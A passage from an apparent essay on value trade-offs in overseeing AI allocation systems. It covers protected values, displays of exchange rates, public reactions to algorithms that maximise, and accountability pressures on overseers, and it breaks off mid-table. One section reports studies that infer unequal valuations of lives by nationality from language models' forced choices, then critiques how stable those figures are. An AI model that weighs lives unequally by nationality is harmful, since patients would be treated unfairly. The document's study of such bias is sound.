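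Raz also distinguished direct trades from indirect ones, and this distinction matters more for displays. People who would never sell a friendship will move away for a better-paid job and let the friendship lapse. In Chang's examples, many people would refuse any amount of cash to let someone die, but would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. A hospital budget is an indirect trade, but the sentence "this rule gives up one life for each $400,000 it saves" makes it read like a direct one. Someone could reasonably dislike the sentence and still accept the budget. An overseer who rejects the budget because of the sentence has mistaken an objection to the wording for an objection to the budget.

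### A rate that was nobody's reason

A rate inferred from someone's choices may have played no part in their thinking. An overseer who picks rule B acts as if each point of gap were worth between 0.67 and 1.5 lives. But the overseer may have thought that a 12-point gap amounted to discrimination and a 6-point gap did not. Suppose the vendor then offered a rule that saved 110 lives with a 12-point gap. It would outscore B at every rate in that range, so someone relying on the inferred rate would wrongly expect this overseer to accept it.

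The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a general version of this objection, arguing that many goods have a status instead of a weight. A person who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what they owe to each, without first working out which is worth more. Chang answers that two things can be comparable without a common unit of value, and that comparing them does not commit anyone to maximising anything. That seems right, but an exchange rate does need units, so Chang's argument supports a display that shows options side by side more than one that states a rate.

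The best defence of rates is that they can serve as a warning even when nobody bases a decision on them. The figures of $1 million and $100,000 show the health authority that its programmes differ. If there is a good reason for the difference, somebody can now give it.

Anderson also ties the value of a good to the attitudes that it is rational to have towards it, such as love, respect or awe. This suggests that working with price-like figures could do harm even if every decision stayed the same, because staff might come to see patients as units of output. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the philosophical argument provides no evidence on it. If it does happen, the harm is a reason to keep the figures in the budget committee and away from the bedside, but a much weaker reason for the committee not to look at them.

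### Constraints and absolute priority

Some people hold values that are consistent but imply no finite exchange rate. They may accept a constraint that forbids a kind of act, such as taking organs from dying patients without their consent, no matter how much good it would do. Or they may give one value absolute priority over another, so that even the smallest amount of the first outranks any amount of the second.

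Absolute priority is very hard to live by. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, note that anyone who crosses a street to pick up a large cheque risks their life for money. They add that if public officials average people's valuations of a forest, a single person who calls it infinitely valuable makes the average infinite, and that if two people hold conflicting absolute values, officials cannot use their valuations to reach a decision. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that the idea of infinite value is coherent.

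Chang also rejects absolute priority, since it would make three seconds of human life better than a lifetime of good food. She proposes instead that priority begins only above a threshold. For example, a close friendship may be better than a million dollars or any larger sum, but a stilted acquaintance with the local butcher is not.

Constraints are easier to defend, because people can usually obey any number of prohibitions at once by not acting. They are harder to defend in extreme cases. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) quotes the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought it fanatical to refuse to kill one innocent person when the killing would save a whole nation. Fried denied that this makes right and wrong a matter of degree in ordinary cases. His position does need some account of where catastrophe begins. But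 a threshold is still different from an exchange rate, because below the threshold additional lives make no difference to whether the act is permissible.

The example of the two programmes is persuasive because moving money between them does not involve killing, deceiving or coercing anybody, so few constraints stand in the way. Its lesson extends only to choices like that. Taking organs without consent might also save nine lives, but someone who approves moving the money and forbids taking the organs has not made an arithmetic mistake or contradicted themselves.

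### Rules of thumb that misfire

Even if some constraints are sound, a particular refusal may instead come from a moral heuristic, a simple rule that usually gives the right answer but that people keep applying where the reasons for it are absent. "Never knowingly cause a death" is an excellent rule in ordinary life, but a road authority knows that people will die on any motorway it builds. If its engineers choose a cheaper barrier after calculating that it will mean four more deaths a year, they seem to have killed knowingly. If they choose the same barrier without calculating, they seem at worst careless, although the same number of people die. Anyone who condemns the engineers only in the first case is in effect condemning them for calculating.

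This explanation is plausible for many reactions to displays, but it is hard to prove. When a rule of thumb about facts gives a wrong answer, someone can check the facts. Ethics has no similar check, and a defender of constraints can reply that weighing may be the heuristic, one that works for budgets but fails when rights are at stake.

A rigid rule may also work better in practice than judging each case. Baron and Leshner mention the utilitarian argument that such rules are justified because people are bad at recognising real exceptions. Political terrorists, for example, usually believe that they serve the greater good, and in hindsight they are almost never right. An overseer under pressure to cut costs may be no better at recognising when it is right to set aside patients' consent.

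A refusal to weigh a sacred value is a misfire only if the person who refuses would agree, after thinking about it, that the rule does not fit the case. Showing that the refusal leads to deaths is not enough. Psychologists can test how often people agree after reflection.

### How firm the refusals are

A protected value is one that a person says should not be traded off, whatever the benefit. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. They expected people with protected values to care little about quantity, so that destroying a small forest would seem as bad as destroying a large one. They also expected them to feel the rule as a moral obligation that applies especially to their own conduct. For example, someone might refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase made no difference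 to any forest.

Baron and Leshner tested whether people mean it when they say "never". They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions and asked whether each would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, 57% of the answers were "never", ranging from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing kills dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river. For doctors taking dying patients' organs without consent, the figure was 64%. The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable. They thought of some for 53% of the values they had just called absolute, but changed their answer for only 10%.

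Baron and Leshner conclude from their whole series of experiments that protected values are unstable and open to challenge. This experiment alone only partly supports that conclusion. Many students could imagine an exception, so their "never" was an overstatement. But most of them kept to it, perhaps because the exceptions they imagined seemed too far-fetched to matter.

In a second experiment, 50 people answered a similar list online and could choose among several reasons for calling an action acceptable or unacceptable. They said economic benefits would justify the action in 11% of cases, and saving a human life in 30%. In 38% of cases they could not imagine any situation that would justify it. In later experiments, people were less likely to call a value absolute when the violation was small or improbable. They resolved conflicts between two protected values much as they resolved other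 conflicts, though they tended to feel that such conflicts do not really happen. An overseer who believes that may never have considered what to do when saving lives conflicts with equal treatment, and might first consider it after seeing the conflict in a display.

Other researchers have questioned whether people with protected values ignore consequences. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 undergraduates three scenarios. In one, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish but wipe out some others downstream. Half the students had to name the largest loss at which they would still open the dam. The more protected values these students held, the smaller the losses they accepted (a correlation of −0.57). The other half answered yes or no to each of a series of possible losses (2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species).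 In this group, students with more protected values accepted larger losses (a correlation of 0.38).

Bartels and Medin suggest that the first format draws attention to whether to do any harm at all, while the second assumes a trade-off and draws attention to the net benefit. They report in a note that students who said yes at every level got the highest score for sensitivity to quantity, although they may have ignored the quantities. The second result is therefore better evidence that these students were willing to act than that they were considering the number of fish. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a protected value simply blocks trade-offs.

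*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) provides further evidence against treating these refusals as mere bias. In its environmental scenarios, people with strong protected values made the same choices whether the outcomes were described positively or negatively, while the wording swayed people with few protected values.

A refusal can also mean that the question is too hard. *What's bad is easy* reports an attempt to separate difficulty from disapproval, using 248 participants and 22 scenarios, 18 potentially taboo and four neutral versions for comparison. The researchers combined six measures into a disapproval score from 0 to 24. A car company that declined to recall a model because repairs would cost too much for the lives saved scored 18.51, the highest of all. Charging Black and white customers different rates for life insurance scored 18.41,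 while charging smokers more scored 4.44. The proposals that participants found hardest to think about tended to score in the middle of the range, where logging an old forest to look for a multiple sclerosis drug scored 11.20.

Anyone who did not already favour a proposal also had to name the smallest payment or saving they would accept to approve it. In the potentially taboo scenarios, 46% of all responses were protests: people left the space blank and said that no money would be enough, wrote zero, or demanded absurd sums of up to ten billion dollars. Another 28% named a plausible sum, and 23% had approved of the proposal to begin with. Among answers of $1,000 or more, larger sums went with stronger disapproval, so people who demanded ten million dollars were probably expressing anger rather than naming a price. An interface that makes every overseer enter a number will collect some answers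 like this. The responses would be more informative if overseers could also choose "I object to this trade" or "I need more information".

Bartels found that people's judgments also depend on whether they see the options separately or together. His participants judged policies that would harm some of a resource to prevent greater harm to it. When they judged a policy alone, those who believed more strongly in rules against such harm approved of it less. When they saw both options together, their approval depended on the total harm, and no longer on whether someone would cause the harm or merely allow it. A front shows many options together, so it may affect overseers in the same way. That would correct a misapplied heuristic, but it could equally distract overseers from a constraint they would defend on reflection.

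The refusals in these studies are evidently a mixture of considered limits, exaggerations and confusion. By the standard of calibrated approval, a refusal is an error if the overseer would give it up after learning what would be lost by refusing and thinking it over. If the overseer would still refuse, good oversight requires rejecting the rule. Distress is not a sign of error either, because, as Demaree-Cotton and Kahane argue in *Moral Dilemmas*, a good person should feel torn when strong moral reasons conflict, even if the right option is clear.

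### Drawing a limit instead of a slider

A display can make refusal more likely by misrepresenting what people believe. Suppose the hospital's board forbids any gap in access above 5 points because it thinks a larger one violates patients' right to equal treatment. No setting of a slider selects rule E, which saves the most lives within that limit. A slider also misrepresents the right itself, because at any weight a large enough gain in lives outweighs a violation. Even at a weight of 10, a rule that saved 191 lives with a 12-point gap would score higher than C, although the board would forbid it.

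A line across the front at 5 points avoids both problems, because it keeps E visible and allows no exceptions for any number of lives.

The limit still means that fewer lives are saved. Without it, an overseer who valued a point of gap at one life would choose B, which saves four more lives a year than E. The display can show this, along with the fact that raising the limit to 6 points would save all four. A board that holds the limit as a constraint can read these figures and keep it where it is, because they describe what the board gives up by keeping the limit, not what it would accept in exchange for relaxing it. But the board may also discover that it had meant "about 5". This is worth asking about, because people become much less absolute when violations are small.

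Some rights cannot be plotted on an axis, because a rule either violates them or does not. A rule that allows organs to be taken without consent is one example of a violation. The designer can exclude every rule that violates such a right and mark in grey where the best excluded rule would have fallen. Some people who hold the right sacred would object even to the grey point, because someone had to calculate what is lost by respecting the right. But without that point, the overseer cannot tell how many more lives the excluded rule would save, or check that the designer applied the constraint to the correct rules.

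## How people judge a machine that weighs values

Participants judged Robert, the hospital administrator who weighed a child's transplant against other spending, partly on what his hesitation seemed to reveal about his character. An allocation algorithm does not hesitate and has no character to reveal, so their anger at Robert may not carry over to AI. People might excuse a machine for weighing lives because they expect nothing else from it, or they might object more strongly because nobody in the process appears to care.

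### What people expect of an algorithm

In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) studied seven decisions that a health insurer makes, from choosing who gets advertisements to choosing which medicines to cover. In Study 1, each of 707 participants considered one of these decisions and rated how far a human employee and an algorithm would each make it by maximising, which meant considering data alone, weighing only measurable costs and benefits, and getting the best measured outcome regardless of anything else. On a five-point scale, participants rated the algorithm 0.83 points higher on average, and the difference was similar for all seven decisions. The employee's average rating was also slightly above the midpoint, so participants did not expect great moral subtlety from the employee either.

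In Study 2, 706 participants imagined their insurer was considering replacing the employee with an algorithm. They rated how likely they would be to switch insurers and how acceptable it would be to make the decision by maximising.

| Decision | Acceptability of maximising (1–5) | Intention to leave (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Which medicines to cover | 2.48 | 3.38 |
| Who qualifies for a plan | 2.79 | 2.94 |
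| Which doctors to recommend | 2.84 | 2.68 |
| What premium to charge | 3.05 | 2.57 |
| Which agent a customer gets | 3.12 | 2.11 |
| When to ask about renewal | 3.19 | 1.86 |
| Who gets advertisements | 3.43 | 1.81 |

The two columns rank the decisions in exactly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.96. That figure compares seven averages, which smooth out the differences between people. Among individual participants, the correlation between finding maximisation unacceptable and intending to leave was only about 0.41, so someone's dislike of maximising in medicine moderately predicts whether they would leave.

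Everyone in Study 2 judged an algorithm, so they may have disliked any change in how their insurer handles important decisions. Dietvorst and Bartels partly addressed this in two further studies, with 201 and 405 participants. Participants considered decisions such as who should get shopping coupons and which group a helicopter should rescue from a flood, and rated whether they would prefer a person or an equally accurate algorithm to make each one. The more moral a decision felt to them, the more they preferred the person, and in the larger study this held after the researchers controlled for how important the decision seemed. The researchers also tried, without success, to vary how moral a decision was while keeping everything else about it the same.

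### Training a person to maximise

If people dislike algorithms because algorithms maximise, they should also dislike a human who maximises. Study 4 tested this with 1,605 participants, using the decision about medicines. In the scenario, the insurer promotes the employee who made the decision and gives the job to either a new employee or an algorithm. Half the participants also read that the company's goal was "maximizing specific concrete measures of outcomes", that it would weigh only measurable costs and benefits, and that it would train the new decision-maker accordingly. The table gives the average intention to leave among the 1,500 people who passed a comprehension check.

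| Decision-maker | No mention of maximising | Training to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training raised intentions to leave by 0.56 points for the human but by only 0.17 for the algorithm, which fits the idea that participants had already assumed the algorithm would maximise. The algorithm was still less popular when both had the same training, though the difference shrank from 0.81 points to 0.42. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people may expect a human to keep some moral rules in mind whatever the training. Participants may also have disliked having a machine in the job, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

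An insurer is an awkward example because participants could not tell from the passage about training whose costs and benefits would count. They could reasonably have suspected that the company meant its own profits. Someone who leaves for that reason objects to what the company is maximising, and might not object to a hospital maximising the number of lives saved.

Participants read a short description without figures rather than seeing a trade-off display, and they imagined themselves as customers, not overseers. If the result carries over, a display that reveals how an AI system weighs values should do little further damage to the system's reputation, because it confirms what people already believed. The overseer's reputation is at greater risk. An administrator who studies the hospital's front, chooses a weight of 1 and approves rule B is much like the employee trained to maximise, and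 that training raised intentions to leave by more than three times as much for the employee as for the algorithm.

A display could also show people that their assumption is wrong. Participants who read about the training learned that only measurable costs and benefits would count, whereas a front with a line across it at a gap of 5 points shows that the system works within a limit. Dietvorst and Bartels mention constraints as a possible way to make algorithms acceptable, but doubt that anyone could build in all the moral rules people care about, since there are so many and people disagree about them. That is a good reason not to promise an algorithm that never offends anyone, but a weaker reason against displaying one limit that the hospital's board has already agreed on.

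### Advisors that recommend the greater good

Psychologists at the University of Kent found a similar pattern with advice in four studies of 2,604 people in the UK (Myers and Everett, 2025, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*). An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that recommends what to do in a moral dilemma. Its advice is utilitarian if it favours whatever produces the most good overall, even when that means harming someone.

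In the first study, 1,008 participants read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. A human or AI advisor either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong. Participants trusted the AI less than the human when both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on it for other issues and blamed people more for following it.

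Participants trusted utilitarian advisors, human or AI, less than advisors who refused to sacrifice anyone when the plan used someone's death as the means of saving others, as with the baby. They trusted the utilitarian advisors more when the death was a side effect, as in a dilemma about diverting poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one. This was largely because 70% of participants agreed with the sacrifice in such cases. After the researchers controlled for agreement, the advisors who refused to sacrifice anyone were more trusted in these cases too.

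In the second study, 1,030 participants reported how surprising the advice was. They expected the AI to be more utilitarian than the human, which matches Dietvorst and Bartels's finding about maximising. After controlling for agreement, Myers and Everett also found that recommending a harmful sacrifice reduced trust in human advisors more than in AI advisors. This resembles the result with the insurer's employee but is less secure. There was no significant difference of this kind in the first study, which used the same two dilemmas, the crying baby and one about a motorcyclist (p = 0.17, compared with 0.019 in the second study).

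If the difference is real, Myers and Everett think it might be useful, because an AI advisor could raise options that people avoid mentioning for fear of looking bad. An administrator at the hospital might hesitate to propose rule A to the board because, although it saves the most lives, it leaves the widest gap in access. Software that draws every rule on the front would include A without anyone having to propose it.

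Even when participants agreed with an AI's advice, they were less confident of agreeing with it next time than they were with a human adviser. Myers and Everett interpret this as people believing that good advice from an AI is more likely to be a fluke. An overseer who believes this might approve rule B but remain suspicious of the system that proposed it, which would be sensible if the suspicion led to further checks.

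### The mine train and its engineers

The insurer's customers and the people taking advice were both wary of AI, but the next experiment found no such wariness until it mentioned the AI's designers. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 US adults a story about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. All four will die unless someone diverts the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner.

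Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman was at the switch, and in the second, an advanced repair robot was. The third used the same robot but added that the company's engineers had programmed it. In the last, the robot was also at the switch, but participants judged the engineers and what they should program it to do.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
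|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the robot much as they judged the repairman. But when the story mentioned the engineers, the share who thought the robot should divert the train fell by about ten percentage points, although the robot and the deaths were the same. Opinions of the programmed robot and its engineers were similar, so the drop seems to come from knowing that people designed the robot's behaviour, whether participants were judging the robot or the engineers.

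The comparison with the repairman is less clear. Fewer people thought it permissible for the programmed robot to divert the train than for the repairman (p = 0.027), but views on whether the repairman should divert it did not differ significantly from views on the programmed robot (p = 0.23) or the engineers (p = 0.058). The experiment is therefore better evidence that people judge a machine more strictly when reminded of its makers than that they hold engineers to a higher standard than a worker at the scene. Most people supported diverting the train in every version.

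Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, which people may find worse than a single decision in an emergency. People may also object to giving a machine such a task at all. When participants explained their answers, 7.6% of those who read about the robot raised this second objection, compared with 12.4% for the programmed robot and 5.6% for the engineers. A language model sorted the answers, and Chen and Xie treat this analysis as exploratory. Still, among the robot versions, the objection was least common where support for diverting the train was lowest, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

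If people object specifically to standing rules, overseers will usually face the stricter judgement. The hospital's overseer has time to think and approves a rule for future patients, which is closer to the engineers' position than the repairman's. A display also makes human choices visible, since people who see a weight of 1 on a screen can tell that somebody set it. The hospital might get a milder reaction if it hid the weight and let people think the algorithm acted alone, but that reaction would depend on a mistake about who was responsible and wouldn't show whether the rule is good.

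The experiment also involves a choice between lives, whereas the insurer in the insurance studies weighs a patient's medicine against costs that may be its own. This distinction between tragic and taboo trade-offs might explain why participants accepted a robot operating the switch but not an algorithm making insurance decisions. The emergency might also explain it, or most people may have accepted the robot because they already favoured saving the four miners.

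Of the 1,002 participants, 89 thought diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that, in a tragic choice, a duty to save lives can outweigh the rule against killing even though the rule still applies. An overseer who thinks this way could approve a trade-off and still call it wrong, so asking whether it is morally acceptable is a poor substitute for asking whether to go ahead with it.

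### How researchers inferred a price for lives

In the hospital example, someone chooses the exchange rate between lives and equal access. Researchers can also infer a rate that nobody chose. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its best-known result is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

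The method starts with forced choices. The researchers show the model two outcomes, ask which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". They ask repeatedly, swap the order of the options, and record how often the model picks each one. They then assume that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If μ(x) is the average utility of outcome x and σ²(x) is its variance, the probability that the model picks x over y is

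Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. Equal averages give a probability of 50%, and larger differences move it closer to 0 or 100%. A program finds the averages and variances that best fit the model's choices.

To get exchange rates, the researchers use outcomes that vary the number of lives in a given country, such as one life or a hundred. For each country they fit the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where U is utility and N is the number of lives. They then calculate the exchange rate between two countries from the numbers of lives at which their curves reach the same utility.

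The logarithm can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. Suppose two countries have the same a, but b is higher for one of them by 0.5. The exchange rate is then e^(0.5/a). If a is 1, about 1.6 lives in the country with the lower b equal one life in the other. If a is 0.25, the figure is 7.4, although the difference in utility is still 0.5. A small a means that the model's choices barely respond to the number of lives. An exchange rate of ten to one could therefore reflect either a strong preference between countries or a weak one combined with near-indifference to the number of lives.

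The question can also be read in more than one way. Preferring one state of the world to another is different from deciding whom to save, and the prompt does not tell the model that it is dispatching an ambulance or managing a waiting list. Mazeika and colleagues did test whether superficial changes mattered. They translated the questions into other languages, altered the punctuation and phrasing, relabelled the options and inserted long passages about software, and the model's utilities stayed highly correlated.

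### How the rates reached the public

The Center for AI Safety, where most of the team worked, announced the finding in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* under the label "Unequal valuation of human lives". In October 2025, the blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models in *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*. A forum user who reposted the essay summarised the original result as GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones, then gave a ranking of eleven nationalities. One reader wrote of "gruesome ratios".

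Another commenter on *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* thought the discussion had missed something more important. Mazeika had said that letting the models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1". The commenter concluded that the effect disappears in reasoning models, which goes further than Mazeika did. These reactions come from a few people on AI forums, so they do not show how the wider public would respond, but they do show how easily people repeat a ratio without mentioning the forced choices and fitted curves behind it.

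### Whether the rates are stable

*Utility Engineering* did not give the models the option of rating two groups of lives as equally important. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the effect of adding that option. GPT-4o compared lives in every pair of 11 countries on two rating scales. Its answers produced a hierarchy of countries on the four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side. When the five-point scale offered a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

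Other models also give neutral answers when allowed to. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers asked 24 models to state their preferences, and the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. Forcing a choice can therefore make indifference look like a preference.

The preferences may still be real. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option rarely changed the results by more than five percentage points. When the models did choose a group, their answers leaned much the same way as before. A model may therefore answer "no preference" whenever it can and still favour one group when it has to choose. That matters for a system that allocates livers, because one liver cannot go to two patients. A fair system would need a neutral way to break ties, such as waiting time or a lottery.

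The task in which a question is asked also affects how models trade off outcomes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same pairs of outcomes with no context and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They let the models reason before choosing. Broad priorities were similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. Exchange rates were less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and outcomes about human life varied by a factor of about 1.9, and the rankings of outcomes about human life were among the least consistent.

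Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, not the number of lives in one country that equal a life in another, so their 2.47 cannot serve as a margin of error for the ten-to-one figure. Even if it could, a range of about 6 to 16 would still be far from one-to-one. Their result is better evidence against quoting a single figure than against the existence of any bias.

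They also found that paraphrasing a question had much less effect than changing the task, though they tested both on only one model and only with country comparisons. This fits the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*. A rate can stay roughly the same under rewording and translation but still change when the model writes a Reddit post instead of answering a bare question.

Inferred rates are also unreliable for routine trade-offs that don't involve lives. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes tests in which six models judged flights, apartments and hotels on behalf of a user. The money values researchers inferred from the answers were persistently inconsistent, especially across question types.

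A model may not act on such preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. The paper still reports a gap between these preferences and what the models do elsewhere. An inferred rate of ten to one is therefore a reason to investigate an allocation system built on the model, but it is weak evidence of how that system treats patients.

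The Center for AI Safety's public *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* now ranks people, companies and countries according to the forced choices of models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The questions are about which of two countries a model trusts more or would rather see gain influence, not about lives. Anyone can read the exact prompts, which is a clear improvement on showing only a ratio.

Two of its settings still affect what people see. The models answer with their extended reasoning turned off, and the scoring drops any refusal to choose. The scores use the Elo scale from chess. A 400-point lead means that a model would pick one country over another about ten times as often as the reverse, but a hurried reader could easily think the model values that country ten times as much.

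### Finding out what someone objects to

Suppose a display shows a hospital overseer that an AI system gives up ten lives in one group of patients to save one in another. The overseer might think the rate is wrong because every life should count equally. Or they might think that nobody should weigh lives against each other, whatever the rate, or that a machine should not make the decision. They could call the trade-off "gruesome" for any of these reasons, and if the display offers only a "reject" button, their response won't show which one they had in mind.

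Changing one feature at a time would help show which objection an overseer has. Setting the hospital's rate to one for one should satisfy an overseer who objected to the rate. An overseer who objected to a machine deciding would still be unhappy, but might accept the same rate from a committee of doctors. If neither change helps, the overseer probably objects to weighing lives at all, and may prefer a lottery or a fixed limit. People can hold more than one of these objections.

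Objections to maximising and to algorithms can also overlap. In the insurance experiment, training a human to maximise raised intentions to leave by 0.56 points, and using an algorithm with no mention of maximising raised them by 0.81. Doing both raised them by 0.98, well short of the sum of 1.37. Some of the apparent hostility to machines is probably hostility to the weighing that people expect machines to do, so a hospital that asked only whether people minded an AI making the decision would not be able to separate the two.

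Each objection calls for a different response. A display is meant to let overseers object to the rate, and the hospital can respond by changing the weight. That won't help an overseer who objects to all weighing, who needs to see what would be lost under a limit before settling on one. An overseer who objects to the machine may, for example, want a person to be accountable for the decision. Giving a doctor the final say might meet that concern, if the doctor has the time and authority to overrule the system.

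When the rate is inferred, there may be no weight to change. An overseer worried by a ten-to-one rate should have the system rank realistic patient records that differ only in nationality, using the instructions it would have in actual use. If nationality changes who gets the liver, the overseer has found a bias in the system's decisions and can reject the system without settling what the model "really" values.

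## Accountability, blame and evasion among those who must decide

An overseer who approves rule B at the hospital may have to defend it to the board, a newspaper or a court. People often get angry at someone who openly weighs a life against an ordinary good. An overseer who expects that anger may put off the decision, pass it to someone else or describe it so vaguely that nobody can tell what it gave up. A trade-off display could encourage such evasion even among overseers who understand every number on the screen.

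### Answering for results and answering for methods

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of the research on sacred values, has also studied accountability. He told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences how people decide, but not always for the better. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) review which ground rules make accountability reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The ground rules that matter most for displays are what people have to answer for and whether they know what their audience thinks.

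Outcome accountability means the hospital's overseer answers for results, such as the number of deaths after a year. Process accountability covers how they chose, including whether they compared the available rules, checked the figures and had reasons for the weight. Outcome accountability can distort a trade-off when one value is easier to count than the other. If the board reviews only deaths, the overseer has a good reason to pick rule A, whatever they think of its 12-point gap in access. Process accountability avoids this problem, but an overseer who followed every step can escape blame for a bad rule.

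Experiments comparing process and outcome accountability have mixed results. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* reports three studies in which people combined several cues into one judgement. Process accountability improved their judgement in relatively simple tasks, but this advantage did not extend to complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on another. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who were accountable for both process and outcome were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes. A hospital board could combine the two by asking the overseer to justify the weight now, then checking a year later whether the rule had saved as many lives and left as small a gap as the display predicted.

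People also adjust to what their audience wants to hear. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) predict that people who know the audience's views, and have not yet committed themselves, will take the easy course and adopt an acceptable position (conformity). People who don't know the audience's views are more likely to consider the problem from several sides (complexity). Those who have already committed themselves tend to find more reasons for what they did (bolstering).

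Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of this research, describes a 1983 experiment that fits the first two predictions. People who had to justify themselves to someone they knew was liberal or conservative moved their stated positions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. People who didn't know the views of the person they had to answer to kept their positions and thought in more complex ways. In a study about a murder trial, accountability made people more open to the evidence only if they knew before seeing it that they would have to justify their judgement.

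These results suggest telling overseers, before they open the display, that they will have to justify their choice to people who disagree with one another. An overseer who knows that the board's chair cares only about equal access can pick rule C without looking at how many fewer lives it saves. Publicizing the choice early carries a different risk, because an overseer who has defended B in public for six months has a reason to dispute a later finding that B really leaves a gap of 13 points.

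### A drug that kills some people and saves others

An overseer who replaces one allocation rule with another usually makes some patients worse off, even if many more benefit. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, studied a similar choice. As Fiske and Tetlock describe the design, participants played regulators at the US Food and Drug Administration and judged whether an anti-clotting drug called Carozile should be on the market. Some were told the drug was already in use, and others that it was still banned. Its side effects would kill 0, 100 or 300 people, and it would save 300, 600 or 900. Nobody could know beforehand who would live or die. Participants either gave their judgements anonymously or expected to answer for them in public.

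Participants accepted the drug more readily when it would kill fewer people or save more. But they tolerated less risk from a drug that was still banned, and less when they expected to answer for their decision. Accountable participants who considered a banned drug with 100 or 300 expected deaths were especially likely to evade the decision. They could delay it for up to a year, although the researchers had told them there was virtually no chance that anyone would find a drug without side effects in that time. They could also refer it to a fictitious Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis, and many more of them wanted to do so.

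Tetlock and Boettger think two causes reinforced each other. People generally mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and the victims of a change are likely to complain more loudly than its beneficiaries give thanks. A regulator who approves Carozile will hear from the families of those it kills, whereas most of the people it saves will never know they would have died.

Some of the refusals may not have been mistakes. Someone who thinks it wrong to cause a death can reasonably reject a drug that kills 100 people and saves 900, and having to justify the decision may have made participants take that principle more seriously. Delay postpones the blame but is harder to defend. The regulator should reject the drug if causing the deaths is wrong, and approve it if the benefits justify them. Neither view supports waiting a year when there is almost no prospect of a better drug.

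Accountability also made these participants think in more complex ways, as its advocates hope. But the most complex thinkers were particularly uncomfortable with both options, which led them to delay the decision or refer it to others. A board that judged its overseer by the subtlety of a report on rules A to E might therefore fail to notice that the overseer had not chosen a rule.

The participants were playing a role, and none of them was overseeing an AI system. A real overseer has a career to lose, which should strengthen the temptation to evade the decision, but may also face a legal deadline. AI also offers a less obvious way to pass on a decision. A regulator who refers a drug to another agency has visibly given up the choice, whereas an overseer who approves whatever rule the software recommends may have given it up just as completely while appearing to have made a judgement. A hospital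 could measure this by occasionally having the system recommend rule D, which saves fewer lives than B and leaves a wider gap, and counting how many overseers approve it.

### What mock jurors did to a company that calculated

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu caught fire and burned six people. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) that the award was so large partly because the company had explicitly compared the risk of fire with the cost of changing the design. He tested this explanation on 489 people eligible for jury service.

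Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, describes the main versions of the scenario used in the first study and in a follow-up with 206 new participants. In the first study, a carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, on a safer electrical system. It chose not to, and a court awarded victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much. The last two rows of the table come from the follow-up.

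| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
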